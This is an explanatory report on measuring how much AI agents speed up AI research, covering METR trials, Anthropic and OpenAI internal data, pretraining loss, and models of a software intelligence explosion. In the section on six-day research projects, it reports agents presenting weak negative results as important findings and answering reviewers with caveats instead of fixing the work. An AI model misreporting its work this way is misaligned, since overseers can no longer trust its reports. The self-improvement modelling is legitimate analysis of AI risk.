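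The problems also came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, but it is what the skeptics would predict. The test also doesn't measure how well the models choose problems.

### Choosing the next step

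Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in a research investigation. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, from early 2026 sessions in which the researcher and Claude had investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better.

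Anthropic chose moments when a person had picked a poor next step, and a judge compared that step with a model's suggestion. The best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

How the two results combine depends on how often researchers go wrong. If a share p of all decisions are like the first set and the rest are like the second, the model wins

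0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of the comparisons. This exceeds one half only when p is above about 0.68. In other words, the model would have the better suggestion most of the time only if researchers were making poor choices in more than two-thirds of their decisions. That seems unlikely for skilled people, although a model that catches some of their mistakes is still useful.

The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence, since the models were tested on the same moments and assessed by the same kind of judge. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew that the researcher's step had led nowhere but had to guess where the alternative would have led.

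### Choosing what to study

With less guidance, agents produce plenty of reasonable ideas but have trouble choosing among them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language technology. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments and ranked them by how worthwhile they would be to run. Separate agents then ran every experiment, whatever its rank, and three models judged the results.

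The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. Five percent of the experiments that ran opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same check first, whether they worked alone or as a team of copies. Two of these models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so the convergence that Salvaggio describes can happen between models from different companies.

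The experiment a model ranked highest was also the judges' favorite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But the first experiment a model wrote did about as well, so Kanke found no evidence that the ranking helped. The study didn't compare the models with human researchers, who might also rank their own ideas badly. Kanke cites earlier work in which experts rated models' ideas as more novel than people's, but that advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

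In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals and checked how closely these matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached 26 percent of the human level in which papers they cited and 18 percent in the ideas themselves. They could identify a field's topics and methods but seldom proposed the specific approaches its researchers took. Because the study measured resemblance to published work rather than quality, a brilliant proposal that nobody pursued would count as a miss, while a fashionable dead end would count as a hit.

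Agents can already choose a research question and carry it through to a finished paper. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes one that did this five times without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers as possibly suitable for a workshop but not a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had checked the AI reviewers' judgments against human decisions.

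### A question and six days

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on whole research projects. They obtained the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for the use of AI models, and additional computing time for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would any other submission.

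The agents read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first ideas also resembled the researchers' own.

The agents dropped their ambitious ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. AI reviewers criticized the drafts round after round, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The human reviewers gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of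 the same mistakes when the researchers tried it on one of the questions.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. But the AI reviewers had found many of the same faults, so bias probably doesn't explain such low marks. Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

A comparison with TasteVal suggests that the difficulty lies in starting with only a question and having to decide what would count as an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 came nowhere near the human standard when it had to do this, whereas on TasteVal its multiplier was 0.84, close to the best human experts. The comparison is rough because the tasks and standards differ, but it fits the skeptics' prediction well.

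OpenAI's internal data show a similar division of labor. The company sorted its researchers' use of coding agents by type of activity, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Use increased in every category between January and August 2026, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text the agents produced. That measure somewhat understates planning, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

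The agents' success rates rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but the agents needed more human steering on more complex tasks. The figures come from real work, but they leave out tasks that researchers never gave to an agent because they expected it to fail, and tasks whose outcome OpenAI could not determine.

### How much taste AI progress needs

Anthropic argues that even if Claude never developed the taste to choose research directions, each researcher could steer far more work than before. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Anthropic says Claude is good at.

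Jaffe and Sherburn provide some support for this. They sorted 540 of the models' entries by originality and found that none contained a truly new component. The better entries mostly combined known methods. The experts' entries had no new components either. Of these, 72 percent combined known methods, 20 percent adjusted an existing recipe, and 8 percent modified a known method. So on problems of this size, a lack of invention did not put models at a disadvantage. It is less clear whether that holds for years of work at a frontier developer, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of such work is open-ended.

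But incremental progress needs taste too, because somebody has to decide which of several hundred small improvements to combine and which to test on an expensive model. Anthropic writes that its employees now have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. When running an experiment takes little human time, choosing the right one becomes a larger part of the job. Anthropic's reply therefore convincingly argues that agents speed up research under human direction, but it does not show that research could continue without that direction.

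Anthropic also suggests that models may lack taste only for a while and then acquire it, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The TasteVal results suggest that this is already happening with designing experiments. The tests of choosing problems, by Kanke and by Zhong and colleagues, are too recent to show a trend, so Anthropic's suggestion is still a guess for that skill.

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 make it more plausible than it was a year ago that skill at coding carries over to AI research. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach at first but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz reported that month. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes how an internal model, with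 no human input, found the core of a new algorithm for a famous logic problem. A widely used conjecture had implied that no algorithm so fast could exist.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models cannot have important new ideas. They are much weaker evidence about whether models can choose good problems, because generations of mathematicians had established that these two were worth solving. A computer could also check every step of the proofs, and the skeptics expect models to do well when such a check exists. AI researchers have no such check for a new training method. They can try it on a small model, but they still have to judge whether the gain will last in a large one before paying for the full run.

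## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

It is hard to measure how much agents have sped up AI research, because nobody can watch the same company do the same year of research without AI. Researchers instead count lines of code, ask staff how much AI helps them, log what the agents do, or track how quickly the finished models improve.

Code volume is the weakest of these measures, and the pace of model improvement is the strongest because the research aims to produce better models. But models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. A controlled experiment would separate the causes, and so far researchers have run such experiments only on single programming tasks.

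### The trial that found a slowdown

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly worked on well-known open-source projects. The programmers supplied 246 tasks from those projects, and the tasks took two hours on average. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred AI use and measured how long the work took. Most of the programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, according to a later update (METR, 2026). Yet they believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

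The interval comes close to zero, so the true slowdown may have been very small. But even its most favorable end is far from what the programmers believed, and METR (2025) considers the evidence for their overestimate stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The overestimate is also more relevant today, because coding tools have changed a great deal since then but people may still misjudge how much time AI saves them.

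METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the original programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so the raw results are weak evidence of any speedup. METR thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

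An experiment can miss the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each. The total falls from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of more than a fifth. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

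METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people. Timing the work became harder too, because programmers often worked on something else while waiting for an agent. METR concluded that programmers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. Even a perfect version of the trial would measure the speedup on open-source software, while researchers at frontier developers do different work with stronger, unreleased models.

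### Lines of code

Most public figures on work inside the developers come from the developers themselves. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September 2026, up from more than 80 percent in May, according to the securities filing that Infobae summarizes in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). This share doesn't measure how much Claude sped up the work, because it would reach 100 percent even if engineers used Claude to write all the same programs at the same speed as before.

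Code per engineer is a little more informative. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, up from about 2.5 times as much at the end of 2025. For the third quarter of 2026, Infobae reported a figure of more than 45 times the 2024 level. The company may not have counted the same way both times, but if it did, code output rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, and it is hard to believe that research sped up that much.

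Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that models tend to write longer programs than people do. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. Another reason is that when code takes less effort to write, people take on more jobs that they would once have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but they did not amount to four years of progress toward a better model.

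Code quality does not seem to explain much of the increase. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

### From faster coding to faster research

A large gain in coding speed becomes a smaller gain for the whole project, as in the earlier example where engineers became four times as fast and the project only 1.6 times. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law:

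S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Here p is the share of the original time that went to the part that gets faster, k is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole. If half of research time is coding and coding becomes 8 times faster, then

S = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 8) = 1 / 0.5625 ≈ 1.8

If coding were half of the work and became 45 times faster, the overall speedup, S, would be only 1.96. It could never reach 2, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. Anthropic has seen a sign of this limit in its own work, where agents now write code faster than people can review it.

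Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. With the same mix, the people in the example would finish projects 1.8 times as fast and produce 1.8 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much, so they must have changed their mix of work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this change to estimate how much more research they get done.

Kwa's simplest model treats research as the product of two ingredients:

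research output = C^a × N^(1 − a)

C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, such as thinking and discussing results, and a is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If a is one half and researchers produce eight times as much code but no more of everything else, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Surprisingly, Kwa's estimated uplift stays fairly close to 2.8 whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers gain little from extra code and spend more of their time on other tasks. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast, which would free a great deal of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and coding needs to be only about four times as fast to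 produce that much.

This estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is its weak point. Kwa's rough central estimate is that AI makes programs 1.83 times as long. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of 2.1. Nate Rush, who read a draft, thought that much of the remaining code might have very little value, leaving perhaps 2.5 times as much that mattered. The same formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa considers a figure below 2 unlikely and settles on about 2.5, but other people at METR disagree.

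An uplift of that size would still not double the pace of research, because experiments also need computing power. To estimate the speedup of research and development as a whole, Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the uplift to the power 0.55. By this rule, an uplift of 2.8 gives a speedup of about 1.8, and a doubling would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the effect of AI on its overall progress was well short of a doubling.

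### What staff believe

Surveys avoid the problem of counting worthless code, since respondents can ignore it when they estimate how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway.

Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of what METR had found about programmers' estimates. The programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of nearly 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their fourfold estimate would fall to a little under three. But nobody knows whether they made the same error. They have far more practice with these tools, and they were comparing their current work with methods many of them had given up months earlier.

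Earlier surveys at Anthropic were even weaker. The company used one in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models could not automate research. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed that the danger was very low but found that the survey provided little evidence for this. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

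By October, some staff were giving much higher estimates. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports estimates as high as 12 times in informal polls on the company's Slack. METR gave these little weight because people had not thought about them for long. The rise since March is more believable than the figure of 12, though the people who answer a quick poll may also be the ones most enthusiastic about AI.

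### What the agents do

Logs of agent activity do not depend on anyone's memory or opinion. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. This figure measures how long agents run, not how much they discover or how many of their experiments succeed (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*).

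The figure comes to about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per day. A researcher could reach that by running one agent all day and night and a second for an hour, or by running several at once during office hours. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, suggests that a threefold gain may be little more than the difference in working hours between agents and people. An hour of an agent's work can be worth more or less than an hour of a person's, depending on the task. Claude once took two hours to find out why a large number of training jobs at Anthropic were crashing, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. But an agent can also spend eight hours overnight on a bad idea and contribute nothing.

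OpenAI also reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments than at the start of the year. The number of experiments is a better measure of research progress than the amount of code, because each experiment can answer a research question. But if researchers run the most promising experiments first, the extra ones will be worth less on average. OpenAI did not expect its overall progress to increase as much as these measures, since research has many other bottlenecks.

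OpenAI's November figures show that its agents' performance varied widely by task. The agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They did well at checking on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex tasks that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Some researchers were using as much as $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. That spending suggests OpenAI finds the agents useful, but here too, high spending is imperfect evidence of value.

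In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If people had kept up their old pace and all of Claude's share was additional, the total would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times what it was. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller if supervising Claude takes time away from that work.

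### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. The fullest public summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

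Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the investigators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic could decline their requests, and midway through the investigation, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

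METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both indexes combine the results of many benchmarks into one score, giving more credit for success on harder ones. They can therefore compare models released years apart, even when newer models have saturated the benchmarks that were hard for older ones. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then.

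| What the estimate covers | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times their earlier pace, gaining in one year roughly what they would once have gained in two. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, then one of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 once METR could include the newest internal models. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR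 calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 when it includes every developer. The index may have underrated Anthropic's older models and made the later rise look too steep, which would be a reason to trust the 1.9 figure less. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that comparing Anthropic with them understates its acceleration. That would be a reason to trust the 1.4 figure less.

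The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, or about 1.3 times using the 1.4 estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. According to EconoTimes, METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training by itself, though researchers spoke of "signs of life".

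Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and some forecasts among the missing material. The redactions make the estimate harder to trust, but they do not suggest that it is too high. METR told readers that its judgment rested partly on evidence it could not show them, knowing that it might lose future access if it criticized redactions. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

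### Other explanations for the doubling

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different account of the same acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that began that year. Scores on the public ECI began to rise about twice as fast across the industry in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, which it trains with large amounts of reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models caused this change and that Anthropic's models did not start improving faster at the time. Anthropic's acceleration came a year later and was about the same size.

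Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents were not yet good enough. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later acceleration could not also have come from large-scale reasoning training, which would have reached Anthropic later. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again on top of reasoning training, the industry's leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

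This objection fits METR's lower figure for all developers and its view that something other than AI helped in late 2025. Ruling out faster growth in training compute does not fully answer it, since a company can change how it uses its compute without buying more. But METR examined data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning as well as its pretraining and still thought AI was the main cause by October 2026. The objection is strong against anyone who relies only on the public scores. Readers who accept METR's judgment have to rely largely on its access to information they cannot see.

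Another commenter, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's graph with Claude's help in *dprkay's Shortform*. The data fit well with one large jump when Anthropic moved to its Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. A single jump can raise the average pace over a year even if research itself has not become much faster. But the graph still shows a meaningful acceleration after the jump.

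The AECI also has limits. It mostly covers tasks with clear answers, which agents are best at and developers can most easily train for. METR warns that high scores may partly reflect training aimed at the benchmarks, and that models already score near the maximum on many of them. Small differences on the few remaining tests can therefore change the estimate a good deal. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI research skills are growing quickly and also becoming harder to measure.

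### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the hidden evidence, also estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's pace of progress.

The first step is to separate the two sources of progress, more computing power and better methods. If each normally supplies 0.5 units of progress a year, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply 1.5 units for total progress to double from 1 unit to 2. They must therefore improve three times as fast. If better methods normally supply two-thirds of progress, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Because the acceleration is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

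Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, researchers' productivity has to rise by the square of the speedup. They have to be four times as productive to find improvements twice as fast, and nine times as productive to find them three times as fast.

Cotra adds a little more because each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and arrives at an uplift of perhaps 10, meaning that researchers would do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading. Ten times as many researchers would help less, because people in a large team spend time coordinating and often have to wait for each other's results.

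The estimate is far above the 2.5 that Kwa inferred from code in the second quarter, but Anthropic's code output has grown since then. If Kwa's square-root rule also held for the later figure of 45 times, the uplift would be 6.7, within the range of 4 to 9 that Cotra gets before the final adjustment. This agreement is not very reassuring, because Kwa's calculation treats every line of code as equally valuable, which is especially doubtful when output rises fivefold in a single quarter. Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate and assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, so it is not independent evidence that AI did.

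### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmark scores depend on which tests go into the index and on how much reinforcement learning a model has had. Pretraining loss depends on neither. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and its loss is the average

loss = −(1 / n) × Σ log p

where n is the number of tokens in a test text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. This average is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure of uncertainty in the earlier example of shrinking a language model.

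In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell at a rate of about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then at about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell at a rate of about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent in the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have predicted a slowdown.

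Loss does not include reinforcement learning, so the late arrival of reasoning training cannot explain this acceleration, though it might explain Anthropic's. A commenter called gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers another explanation that does not involve help from AI. Outside analysts widely believe that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its staff had saved up, and then used computing power that had been growing in the meantime.

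Under this account, the first line is unusually flat and the second unusually steep because work done in 2024 and 2025 appears in the results for 2026. A single line from the start of 2024 to late 2026 would then describe the pace of research better than two lines that meet in February. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation unless another proves better. It fits the timing well, but OpenAI's researchers were also using coding agents heavily by then, so both could have contributed.

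A lower loss also does not translate directly into a more useful model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out everything the model learns later.

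The reverse has happened since February 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor a similar index called the MCI shows the same sudden change. In early December METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas benchmarks usually let a model reason at length, so a model could get much better at predicting tokens without improving as much on benchmarks.

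Results from later models could help show whether gw's explanation is right or AI is finding the improvements. If OpenAI was mostly catching up on delayed work, its models' loss should soon go back to falling more slowly. If AI is finding the improvements, the loss should keep falling steeply after the saved-up ideas run out.

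## Whether the speed-up will compound or meet limits

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but the pace could keep rising, hold steady or fall. Better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last.

Most technologies have a feedback loop, so having one does not by itself settle whether AI's speed-up will compound. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a stronger condition, "self-sustaining acceleration," in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. It defines an "intelligence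 explosion" more strictly, as AI capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time. Physical limits rule that out, but if a model's equations head toward infinity, nothing else in the model is slowing progress down.

### When software progress feeds on itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a case where AI can already do all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles in effectiveness each time total research to date doubles.

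Suppose the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and that two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing.

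Now suppose the difficulty of finding ideas grows more slowly, so that the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third takes 4.5. Two researchers need a month and a half for the second doubling, and four need a little over a month for the third. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so in theory infinitely many doublings would take a total of 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, and a workforce twice as large does it. So

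time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

This ratio is below 1, and progress accelerates, only when r is above 1. In the example that fizzles, r is about 0.63; in the one that explodes, about 1.71.

Software progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles out. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing down. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats the initial jump in speed, when AI takes over all the research, separately from r. A company could see a very large jump even if its r is below 1.

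### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

Researchers can estimate r today by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For computer algorithms in general, Forethought divides a median improvement of 28 percent a year by growth in research effort of roughly 7 percent, which gives an r of 4. The research group Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields, including 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess.

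These figures cover only efficiency, so Forethought raises them to between 1 and 4 to account for the new abilities that software progress also gives AI. It then lowers them to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, and some may have depended on that growth. Both adjustments are largely guesswork, and 1 falls in the middle of the final range.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks a single number hides the important difference between capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Standard models treat many weak researchers as a substitute for one strong researcher, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who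 led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

An intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates from recent data that returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate is barely above 1, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

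In simulations that allow for this uncertainty, an explosion occurs 49 percent of the time. The share is zero when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of its range and 85 percent when it is in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what their experiments need, so the 49 percent is probably too high for an explosion driven by software alone.

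### Why the uplift has to keep growing

Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a roughly tenfold uplift for Anthropic's researchers rests on two formulas. If better methods normally supply a share s of progress, and training compute grows no faster than before, the factor by which those methods must speed up to double the total is

x = (1 + s) / s

The uplift that researchers need is then

uplift = x^(1/g)

where g is the weight of labor, as opposed to computing power, in producing research. Cotra sets g at one-half, so an x between 2 and 3 takes an uplift of 4 to 9.

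The answer depends heavily on g. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, because labor makes up about 70 percent of research spending across the whole economy. The uplift would then need to be about 2.7 to 4.8, compared with 10 to 39 if g is 0.3. A value of 0.7 is probably too high for AI developers, because they spend unusually heavily on computing. Anthropic seems to have assumed a low value in April 2026, when it estimated that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported.

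Cotra raises the estimate from a range of 4 to 9 up to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy improvements faster. Before AI helped much, Anthropic offset this by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. Suppose research effort had to double every 24 months to keep software improving at a constant pace. To keep it improving three times as fast, effort would have to double every 8 months. No company can hire at that rate for long, so the uplift from AI has to make up the difference and keep growing.

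If agents made everyone ten times as fast and then never improved, Anthropic's progress would speed up, then gradually slow toward its old rate as the remaining problems got harder. A doubled pace can therefore last only if each new model adds enough speed to offset the growing difficulty, and it can rise only if each model adds more.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas on scarce chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

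Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a simple version with equal weights,

research = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

where C is computing power for experiments, L is labor and σ is the elasticity. The table shows how much research grows if AI multiplies labor while computing power stays the same. At an elasticity of exactly 1, research is the square root of C times L, which is Cotra's assumption.

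| Elasticity (σ) | Research with 10 times the labor | With 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is below 1, adding AI researchers can't speed up research past a limit set by the available compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion is possible if AI improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

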